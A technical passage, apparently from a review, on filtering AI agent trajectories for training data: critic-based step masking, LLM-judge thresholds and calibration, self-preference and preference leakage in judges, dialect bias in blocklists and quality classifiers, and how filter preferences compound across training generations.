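where w_t is the weight of step t. A harmful step drops out of the sum but stays in the history h_t of the steps that follow, as in Tao and colleagues' masking. They found faulty steps with fixed error patterns, whereas a critic can also flag an edit that runs without complaint and introduces a bug.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post by the same JetBrains Research team, mentions two alternatives to masking. A developer could cut the run off at its first mistake, which loses everything afterwards, or delete the mistaken steps, which produces a history that never happened. Masking avoids both problems. The critic needs only one call per trajectory, and labelling 5,000 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

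The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and Slinko and colleagues tested each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passing runs and 5,000 failed runs, failed runs masked | 32.2% |
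| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs, all masked | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone gave the student most of the improvement, presumably because even a failing teacher shows how to use the tools. Masking the failed runs in the mixed set raised the score from 28.5% to 32.2%, with 10,000 trajectories in each set. The masked mixed set beat passing runs alone by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it had twice as many trajectories. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues repeated the training only for the two sets made up entirely of failed runs, where masking added 1.1 points, so the exact size of the other gains is uncertain.

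The critic that produced these gains wasn't very accurate. On 444 steps the team labelled by hand, it caught 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were harmless. It may have caught the most damaging mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Even a poor critic can help when the alternative is to imitate every step of a failed run.

The same critic seems to have hurt training when applied to passing runs. It marked only 4.1% of their steps as harmful, yet masking those steps lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. One plausible reason is that the prompt defines a harmful step as one that moves away from the shortest correct path the critic can come up with. In a run that ends in a correct patch, the agent may have found the bug through a detour. The drop could also be partly training noise.

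### Verdicts, scores and thresholds

A judge that gives a yes/no verdict sets the threshold itself. A numerical score takes more work to define, but the developer can change the threshold afterwards without running the judge again.

Repeated yes/no verdicts give a rough score. Lee and colleagues ask their judge three times and keep a trajectory if at least two verdicts are positive. Suppose a judge accepts a good trajectory 90% of the time and a certain kind of bad one 30% of the time, independently on each call. The two-out-of-three rule accepts 97% of the good ones and 22% of the bad ones. Requiring three positive verdicts would lower those rates to 73% and 3%. The voting rule is therefore part of the filter, because changing it changes which trajectories are kept even when the judge and prompt stay the same.

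To favour well-reasoned runs, Wu and colleagues set their training threshold at 0.65, slightly above the 0.60 they use to evaluate agents. This is a demanding cut-off, since the average process scores of 20 leading models on the text-only part of their benchmark ranged from 0.449 to 0.670. For their training experiment, they also kept only the 5,000 highest-scoring trajectories from a pool of about 20,000. If more than 5,000 passed the threshold, the effective cut-off was higher than 0.65.

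A judge can also compare two trajectories for the same task. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used comparisons as the reward in reinforcement learning for safer agents. The model makes four attempts at a task, and a judge compares each of the six possible pairs. An attempt earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, up to a maximum of 3. Agarwal and colleagues preferred this to labelling each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate", because four attempts with the same label provide no training signal. However, comparisons measure only relative quality, so the least bad of four bad attempts can still score 3. A developer who filters trajectories this way therefore also needs a minimum standard.

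In comparisons, the order of the trajectories can also affect the verdict. Suppose a judge picks whichever trajectory comes first 60% of the time when two are equally good. If the strong teacher's run always comes first, the filter will favour that teacher even when its runs are no better. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so the preference adds random noise instead of a consistent bias. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls, but it also identifies the pairs on which the verdict flips, which a developer can then set aside.

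### How well judges read trajectories

One way to test a judge is to damage a good trajectory on purpose and see whether the judge still prefers the original. *BabelJudge* implements nine kinds of damage: it can alter an argument, remove a required one, add a nonsensical one, swap one tool for another, insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist, drop a step, change a tool's result, cut the run off halfway, or pad it with repeated steps. The developer can then treat the original as the right answer without paying for human labels. Some of these changes may not make the run worse, though, since dropping a step that the agent didn't need could improve it.

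KC defines separate measures for noticing wrong arguments, noticing undefined tools and preferring padded runs. However, it reports results only for ordinary text answers, and from a single small judge, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In English, the judge chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time, but only 63% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. It preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 relevant English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). Those are too few comparisons to settle much about length, and the results don't show how a large model would judge an agent's run. The method is still worth copying, because a developer can apply it to their own judge and trajectories in an afternoon.

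In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair had the same task and tools, and the judge had to pick the better one. They made many of the worse trajectories hard to spot by matching length and format or by making one small change to a good trajectory. They also presented each pair in both orders. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 69.96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 averaged 68.54%, but it scored 84.80% on whether an agent had refused properly and 45.82%, worse than guessing, on the harder multi-turn planning tasks.

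Most of these judges date from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. The labels are imperfect too, since they come mainly from a panel of language models. The recurring errors are more informative than the averages:

- **Effort.** Judges marked down direct answers and rewarded agents for tool calls that the task didn't need.
- **Futile retries.** Judges gave credit for trying again even when the agent repeated the exact call that had just failed.
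- **Outdated plans.** When the user changed the request midway, weaker judges rewarded agents for completing the original one.
- **Late violations.** After a long run of helpful turns, judges often failed to penalise an unsafe final action.

A developer can write the rubric against errors like these. Peng and colleagues' adaptability criterion, for example, names repeated commands as grounds for removal.

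The judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read both trajectories at once. Its size is uncertain because few of the pairs are that long; even in the hardest planning category, a trajectory averages about 6,500 tokens. But coding pipelines routinely keep much longer runs, up to 80,000 tokens in Song and colleagues' case, and testing a judge on short runs doesn't establish that it can evaluate those reliably.

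### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Cost and model family both matter when choosing a judge. Wu and colleagues' scoring adds about 21% to the input tokens that the agents use. Their judge is Claude Opus 4.8, and the training pool includes runs by Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge may favor runs from its own model family. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge runs by GLM-5.1, a model from another developer.

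Developers often check their chosen judge against a second one. *From Procedures to Permissions*, a study of how agents authorise the subagents they delegate work to, reports that its two judges agreed on 91 of 100 trajectories. This is well above chance. If each judge kept 65% of trajectories, as the filter did over the whole pool, and their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree about 54.5% of the time. So both judges' verdicts depend on something the trajectories have in common.

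Two LLM judges that agree on 91 of 100 trajectories may be responding to something other than quality. When two yes/no verdicts differ, exactly one is right, so the nine disagreements contain nine errors. In the other 91 cases, both judges are right or both are wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Their average accuracy can therefore be no higher than 95.5%, but it could be as low as 4.5%. Two models would agree often if both rewarded tidy closing summaries, or if both used a rubric that omitted the same fault.

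Wu and colleagues had four models score the same runs and found an average correlation of 0.81. They conclude that the scores depend on the rubrics rather than the judges' biases. The detailed rubrics probably do help, but all four models used the same ones, so this comparison can't isolate their effect. The highest correlation (0.871) was between two Gemini models, which suggests that model family still has some influence. The comparison with human scores is better evidence that the judge is reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.912 with the average human score, and Cohen's kappa was 0.851 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

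### Calibrating a judge on 200 labelled trajectories

To find out how often a judge is right, a developer needs human labels. Suppose a team draws 200 trajectories at random from its pool, and people who haven't seen the judge's scores label 140 as good and 60 as bad. The judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the team provisionally keeps those with 4 or more. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

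| | Judge keeps | Judge drops |
|---|---|---|
| Humans say good | 110 | 30 |
| Humans say bad | 14 | 46 |

The filter removes 46 of the 60 bad trajectories (77% recall) and 30 of the 140 good ones (a 21% false-positive rate). Of the 124 trajectories it keeps, 14 (11%) are bad. The same scores can be used to calculate these figures for any other threshold.

| Keep if score is | Recall | False-positive rate | Trajectories kept | Bad share of kept set | Agreement with humans |
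|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 30% | 1% | 180 | 23% | 78% |
| 3 or more | 57% | 7% | 156 | 17% | 82% |
| 4 or more | 77% | 21% | 124 | 11% | 78% |
| 5 | 93% | 64% | 54 | 7% | 53% |

Agreement is highest at a threshold of 3, where the filter still keeps 26 of the 60 bad trajectories. Because most trajectories are good, a lenient filter scores well on agreement, and one that kept everything would reach 70%. The team has to weigh the harm of keeping bad trajectories against the loss of good ones. In a pool of 10,000, moving the threshold from 4 to 5 would remove 500 more bad trajectories and 3,000 more good ones. That might be right if the bad runs contain destructive commands, but it probably isn't if they are merely clumsy, given how much Han's students gained from more data.

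With 200 labels, of which 60 are bad trajectories, a measured recall of 77% is compatible with a true value between about 65% and 86%. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of labels and measure the filter on another, because the threshold that scores best on the first set does so partly by chance. Human annotators also disagree with each other. On complex planning tasks, Wang and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.71.

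How the team draws the sample matters just as much. Lee and colleagues checked their judge on 100 trajectories it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. Human annotators disputed 8 of the accepted ones and 2 of the rejected ones, for 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.90. In this sample, the judge caught 98 of 106 bad trajectories, a recall of 92%. But it had accepted 6,265 of the 8,020 trajectories in the AppWorld-style pool, or 78%, so an evenly split sample gives accepted trajectories too little weight. At the same error rates, the whole pool would have about 500 bad trajectories among those kept and about 1,720 among those dropped, which lowers recall to about 77%. The uncertainty in the 8 disputed cases alone gives a range of about 65% to 88%. The false-positive rate, the share of good trajectories rejected, falls from 2% to under 1%.

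The annotators used the same nine requirements as the judge. Their agreement with the judge is good evidence that it applies the rubric as a person would, but it doesn't show that the rubric selects the best examples. For example, the annotators and the judge could both reject a run that solved the task correctly because the agent called one API without first reading its documentation.

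## Measuring what each kind of filter favours

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how often a filter makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes affect some kinds of trajectory more than others. Suppose half the good trajectories in a pool come from one teacher and half from another, and two filters each drop 21% of them. The first filter drops 21% of each teacher's good trajectories. The second drops 2% of one teacher's and 40% of the other's, so 62% of the good trajectories it keeps come from one teacher. Both filters have a recall of 79%, so the difference appears only when recall is calculated separately for each teacher.

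That split takes a few minutes to make but is harder to interpret, because a filter should accept more runs from a teacher that performs better. Researchers who measure self-preference face the same problem and have found several ways to address it.

### Separating self-preference from quality

If a judge is shown pairs of answers, one of them its own, and often picks its own, it may be biased towards its own answers, or its answers may only be better.

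Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract an estimate of the quality difference. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's quality plus the judge's bias. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For an unbiased judge the chance is σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference over all prompts:

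DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Nobody can observe δ, so Chen and colleagues estimate the second term from the verdicts of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In practice, the DBG score is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate this panel gives them.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it picked its own 52.3% of the time, which looks like slight self-preference. But the panel picked the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything the judge slightly underrated its own answers.

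The method depends on the panel being accurate on average, though not on every pair. On 100 pairs, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%. The two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs, but their disagreements mostly cancelled out in the average. A preference that the judge shares with the whole panel would not cancel out, and the DBG score would not detect it.

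Part of the measured bias comes from style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a uniform style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for that test. The bias score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

They also fine-tuned two base models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k. The scores fell from 10.5% and 2.1% to 2.1% and 1.1%. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1% and 7.6%. (The text labels both pairs of baselines "Instruct", but the comparison makes sense only if the first pair is the base models.) The two models probably came to write and judge alike, so neither had much distinctive writing of its own to prefer. That removes a bias between the two models but doesn't make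 either a better judge, and they could now share a preference for whatever the conversations had in common.

### Poor judgement can look like self-preference

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a DBG score of 41.7%, while its 14-billion-parameter relative has 2.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but much of that gap could arise because the smaller model is poor at judging. Both models' answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the smaller model's answers must have lost most of the time. If the panel preferred them in 8% of pairs, a judge that chose at random would pick them in 50% and score 42 points without favouring its own answers.

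*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that separates self-preference from errors caused by hard questions. The experimenter measures how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer and how often it votes for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Hard questions raise both rates, so only the amount by which the first exceeds the second counts as self-preference. The method is easy to apply to coding agents because a test suite already shows which runs failed. A developer can compare how often the judge keeps its own failed runs with how often it keeps a comparable model's failed runs on the same tasks.

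### Family preference in evaluations of agents

The *Beyond the Surface* experiments cover instruction-following, translation and factual questions, not agents. For agents, most of the evidence concerns model families. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four judges score simulated conversations in which agents handled customers' complaints. The judges used the rating scale differently, so the analysis standardised each judge's scores first. Every judge gave its largest relative advantage to agents from its own family. All four effects were statistically significant, and GPT-5's was the weakest. The judges also favoured or penalised other families, so a judge from an unrelated developer isn't necessarily neutral between two teacher models.

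*GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that complete tasks for simulated users, compares two judges using a difference of differences. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference between the judges' scores (Opus minus GPT-5.5) was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others on a 7-point scale. General leniency by Opus can't explain that gap, but GPT-5.5 being too harsh on Claude agents could. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, and *GAUGE* treats the effect as a caveat on the absolute scores.

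That caveat matters more for a filter than for a leaderboard, which depends only on the ranking. A filter with a fixed cut-off depends on the absolute scores, so raising one family's scores by three quarters of a point lets through all of that family's runs that were just below the cut-off.

Other results are weaker or mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's win rate for its own family with the average from the other judges. Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge rated a model from its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed least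 with human annotators. *Counsel* (2026) counts how often judges criticise single steps by agents from their own family and from others. This measure suits a step-level filter, but on its own it has the same weakness as a raw win rate, since one family's steps may deserve less criticism.

### What hiding the author's name achieves

Removing model names from trajectories before the judge reads them is an easy precaution, but in a test on medical answers it removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank an outside panel gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even after corrections for presentation order and for how generous each judge was overall.

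Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result. Their judges scored selections instead of generated prose, which leaves little room for a recognisable style. With authorship hidden, and after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge, self-preference disappeared and judges slightly favoured others' selections. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

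These results are consistent with each other if blind self-preference depends mostly on the text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether three properties of the text explain the bias. It measured the bias as a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. The bias grew with output length. Familiarity, measured by how predictable the text is to the judge, didn't fully explain it. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. The bias was much stronger on outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

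An agent trajectory contains both prose and tool calls, so a judge that is given the agent's reasoning can respond to far more style than one that is given only commands and results. Removing names has no downside and is worth doing, but most of the bias may be in the remaining text.

### How preference leakage works

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the model that generates a student's training data is related to the model that later evaluates the student. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes self-preference, a bias in the evaluator, from leakage, a flaw in the set-up. Leakage occurs when training and evaluation use overlapping signals, and it produces apparent improvements that an independent evaluator wouldn't find.

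In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues took two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students from each base model in pairs, using two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

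Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

where AVG(i,j) is the average of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons. Then each student wins 60% with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. Each is 10 points above that average, or 20% of it, so the score is 20%.

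The score compares two judges on the same answers, so a better student doesn't raise it by itself, but a difference in the judges' accuracy can. Suppose one student is better than the other, and its teacher is an accurate judge that gives it 70%. The other judge is noisy and gives it 55%. The formula then yields 16%, even though neither judge favours its own student. If the accurate judge had taught the worse student, the formula would yield −16%.

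With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%). Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so developers can't assume that leakage is the same for any two models.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and data generator, using only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

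| Relation | Who generated the data and who judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did both | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | A student of each judge generated data for a new student, from the instructions it had trained on | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | As above, but from new instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated; GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
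| Same family, different series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated; GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The most striking result is in the inheritance rows, where the score hardly fell even though the judge had written none of the new student's training data and its preferences had passed through an intermediate model. The low figure for different series is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges in that row are also older and weaker, and a noisier judge shows less of any preference.

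Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers (accuracy around chance), but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove stylistic features from the answers, the GPT and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, which is a concern for anyone judging coding agents. It also grew with the share of related synthetic data in the training set, with no safe threshold. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, prompting the judge to avoid the bias raised it slightly, from 17.8 to 18.3, while adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

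### When the teacher judges its own trajectories

A teacher that filters its own runs is an example of the closest of these relations. However, the 23.6% does not estimate how its filter would behave, because the judges in Li and colleagues' experiment compared students that had already been trained and did not choose training data.

The effect of a judge's preference for its own runs depends on which other teachers contribute to the pool. If the judge and an equally good teacher each supply half the runs, and the judge accepts 70% of its own and 55% of the other teacher's, its share rises from 50% of the pool to 56% of the filtered set. If the judge supplies the whole pool, a uniform bonus for its own work acts like a lower cut-off and lets more bad runs through. A judge that prefers the runs most typical of its own style also shifts the set towards that style, which is the main concern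 when the student becomes the next teacher.

One side experiment comes closer to filtering, because the related model chose between texts instead of supplying them. Li and colleagues took a student already tuned on human-written data, sampled two responses to each instruction, and asked each large model which was better. They then trained the student on these preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The leakage score was 5.2%. This suggests that selection transfers a judge's preferences less strongly than imitation does, though some of the drop may come from the training method.

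If the teacher model generates the trajectories, filters them and then scores the student, some of the student's apparent improvement may only reflect its resemblance to the judge. Scoring the student with a test suite, where one exists, avoids this problem. Otherwise, the final judge should come from a different model family, preferably one that was not trained on the teacher's output.

### Training data that lowers self-preference

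Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether a judge's fine-tuning data affects its self-preference. They tuned two Llama 3.1 models on about 15,000 questions with answers from one of three sources: people, a single Llama model, or four models from different developers. The tuned models compared summaries of 100 news articles, with each pair presented in both orders. The score is the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average preference for the others, so 0 means no preference.

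| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Four models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges cover data generated by small, medium and large models. Human data reduced self-preference the most, and data from several models reduced it somewhat more than data from a single model.

This preference isn't corrected for quality, so the 0.258 might partly reflect better summaries. All the judges read the same summaries, so changes in quality can't explain the differences between rows, but a loss of discernment might. After tuning on human data, the 8B judge picked every model's summaries almost exactly half the time and had no preference between human and machine writing. It may be unbiased, or it may have stopped telling summaries apart. A developer who wants to use such a judge as a filter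 should check its recall as well as its self-preference.

### Whose text word lists and classifiers remove

Unlike an LLM judge, a fixed rule has no related models to favour, but it can still remove one group's text far more often than another's. The best-documented case is C4, a large web corpus for pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from general text. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

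In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recovered the dropped pages and used an automatic classifier to sort them by dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 dropped pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. An agent pipeline that reuses such a list is likely to have similar losses. For example, a browsing agent that looks up screening guidelines for cervical cancer will pick up blocked words in its trajectory on nearly every page.

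Replacing the list with a trained model doesn't necessarily help. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models that rate quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers trained with Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is mostly in White Mainstream English. Six of the 16 filters use a language model's ratings, directly or through a smaller model trained on them, and at least five of those six are among the 13.

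The labels in this audit are a weak point. Deas and colleagues used pages to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. Native speakers who read C4 pages in that range found features of African American Language in less than a third of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the gap may therefore come from filters that rightly reject keyword spam. The same doubt applies to the 42% for C4, which depends on the same classifier. Deas and colleagues also tested transcripts of real conversation, which 11 of the 16 filters rated above song lyrics and tweets, but that test included no White Mainstream English transcripts for comparison.

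*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared how often four pretraining filters and three guardrails flagged sentences that mention particular groups. Guardrails are language models that block unsafe text when a system is in use. The filters were the C4 blocklist, a separate list of slurs, and two trained toxicity classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The flagging rates of the C4 blocklist and all three guardrails were skewed in the same direction.

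| Sentences that mention | C4 blocklist | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The other filters often behaved differently. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains few words about transgender people. Dolma flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%. The results didn't divide by whether a filter used rules or a model, since two word lists gave different results, while three language models from different developers gave results fairly close to those of a list of sexual vocabulary.

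These percentages are much higher than the rates on ordinary web text because at least one of the four filters had already flagged every sentence in the sample. A region needed only 50 sentences to qualify. Two annotators said they would keep 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read and 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged ones. Both figures are probably inflated because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The audit is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their frequency.

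### A quality classifier that doesn't copy its model text

A more general problem with classifier-based quality filtering is what the score means. A developer trains a classifier to distinguish a small collection of good text from a large web crawl, then keeps the crawled documents that it scores as most like the good text. The usual explanation is that the student then learns from text close to the good collection.

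In the Apple study *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation. They trained models with 350 million parameters on progressively smaller top fractions of a crawl, then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their loss on the good text itself. With most choices of good text, stricter filtering raised accuracy, but the loss on the good text usually fell at first and then rose. For two collections of good text, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

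The explanation is in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier ranks a document x by the ratio

r(x) = p_good(x) / p_crawl(x)

which is how common such a document is in the good text divided by how common it is in the crawl. Suppose essays make up 10% of the good text and 20% of the crawl, while worked exam answers make up 2% and 0.1%. Essays are five times as common in the good text, but their ratio is 0.5 and that of the exam answers is 20. A strict filter keeps the exam answers and drops the essays. It selects for being unlike the crawl as much as for being like the good text.

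In effect, the classifier filters the good collection too. Nait Saada and colleagues split one collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top-scoring part kept falling, while the loss on the bottom part rose sharply. The top-scoring parts were also closer to the science questions, which explains why accuracy improved. They also tried importance sampling, which is meant to reproduce the good collection's mix. Compared with the classifier, it gave a lower loss on the good text but also lower accuracy, except when the good text was the benchmark itself.

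The classifier also learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because one collection, OpenOrca, has shorter documents than the crawl. Changing the lengths in the OpenOrca sample didn't remove this bias. It went away only when the crawl sample had matching lengths as well.

The same thing could happen with trajectories. If a developer trains a classifier to separate 500 hand-picked runs from the rest of the pool, and the hand-picked runs are short because people prefer reading short ones, the classifier will favour short runs. Even if a student model trained on the selected runs scored higher, that would not show that the classifier had learned what the developer meant by quality, since scores can rise for other reasons.

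### An acceptance-rate test

A developer can check any filter for such preferences by recording its verdict on every trajectory, including the dropped ones, along with the source model, length, style, task type and outcome. The basic check is to compare acceptance rates among runs with the same outcome. Here is an invented example with two teachers and 1,000 runs from each.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
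|---|---|---|
| Passing runs kept | 560 of 700 (80%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Failing runs kept | 60 of 300 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All runs kept | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

Overall, the filter accepts teacher A's runs 28 percentage points more often, mostly because A solves more tasks. Among runs with the same outcome, the difference is 10 points. If the developer also requires every run to pass its tests, the judge raises A's share of the set only from 63.6% to 66.7%, which may not be worth fixing.

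**Source model.** Passing runs can still differ in quality, and A's may be tidier than B's. Comparing only tasks that both teachers solved helps. The next step is to run a second judge from another family on the same trajectories, following the method of *GAUGE*. If the second judge accepts 75% of the passing runs from each teacher, the two judges differ by 10 points in how they treat A relative to B. Human labels on some of the runs where the judges disagree can show which judge is more accurate.

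To check whether length explains A's advantage, the developer can group the runs into length bands within each task, since harder tasks take longer. If the advantage disappears within bands, the judge was probably responding to length rather than to A. But A's share of the training set still rises, so the developer should report the gap both with and without length held fixed.

The cleanest way to test whether a judge favours a writing style is to rewrite the runs, because this leaves the author, the task and the actions unchanged. For example, a model could expand the agent's explanations in 200 runs without changing the tool calls, and the judge could then assess both versions. Suppose the verdict changes on 30 runs. A noisy judge with no preference would favour each version about 15 times. If the judge favours the wordier version 24 times, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance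 only about 0.1% of the time.

Determining whether a filter favours certain task types requires comparing the mix of tasks in the original pool with the mix in the filtered set. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that its kept trajectories cover several fields, with software engineering, data analytics, and security and compliance together making up the majority. This alone can't show whether the judge favours those fields, since they may already have dominated the original pool.

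The reasons for rejection are worth splitting in the same way. The judge in that study rejected trajectories for wrong or incomplete results (895), for access to protected files (129), and for being unnatural or referring to their own set-up (385). A program could detect much of the file access, but whether a trajectory is "unnatural" depends heavily on the judge's preferences, so a gap between teachers in those rejections would be more suspicious than a gap in rejections for wrong results.

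Rules such as turn limits and error counts need the same test.

Small samples will produce gaps by chance. A developer needs about 290 runs in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 70% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many of the runs come from the same tasks. Someone who checks 20 groupings at that level should expect about one false alarm, so it is best to repeat any surprising result on fresh trajectories before changing the filter.

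## When a model filters the data for its successor

A gap between two acceptance rates that seems too small to fix in a single round can compound when each student becomes the next teacher. If the student also becomes the next judge, the judge's preference can change from round to round.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a share s of the pool has some trait, such as verbosity. The filter keeps a fraction a₁ of the trajectories with the trait and a₀ of those without it, and r is the ratio a₁/a₀. By the one-round formula, the odds of the trait in the kept set are

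s·a₁ / ((1 − s)·a₀) = r × s/(1 − s)

so one round of filtering multiplies the odds by r. If the student then shows the trait exactly as often as its training data does, the next round starts from the new odds. After n rounds,

oddsₙ = rⁿ × odds₀

If a trait appears in 10% of trajectories and a judge keeps 60% of those and 50% of the rest, then r = 1.2 and the trait's odds start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. The first round raises the trait's share only to 11.8%. Five rounds multiply the odds by 2.49, which raises the share to about 22%, and ten multiply them by 6.19, which raises it to about 41%. A developer would need nearly 400 trajectories with the trait and as many without it to detect the gap in acceptance rates reliably.

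The calculation assumes that each student trains only on its predecessor's filtered output and imitates it perfectly, and that the judge never changes. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives very different results for the same starting trait.

| Loop (10% trait, r = 1.2) | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 22% | 41% | 100% |
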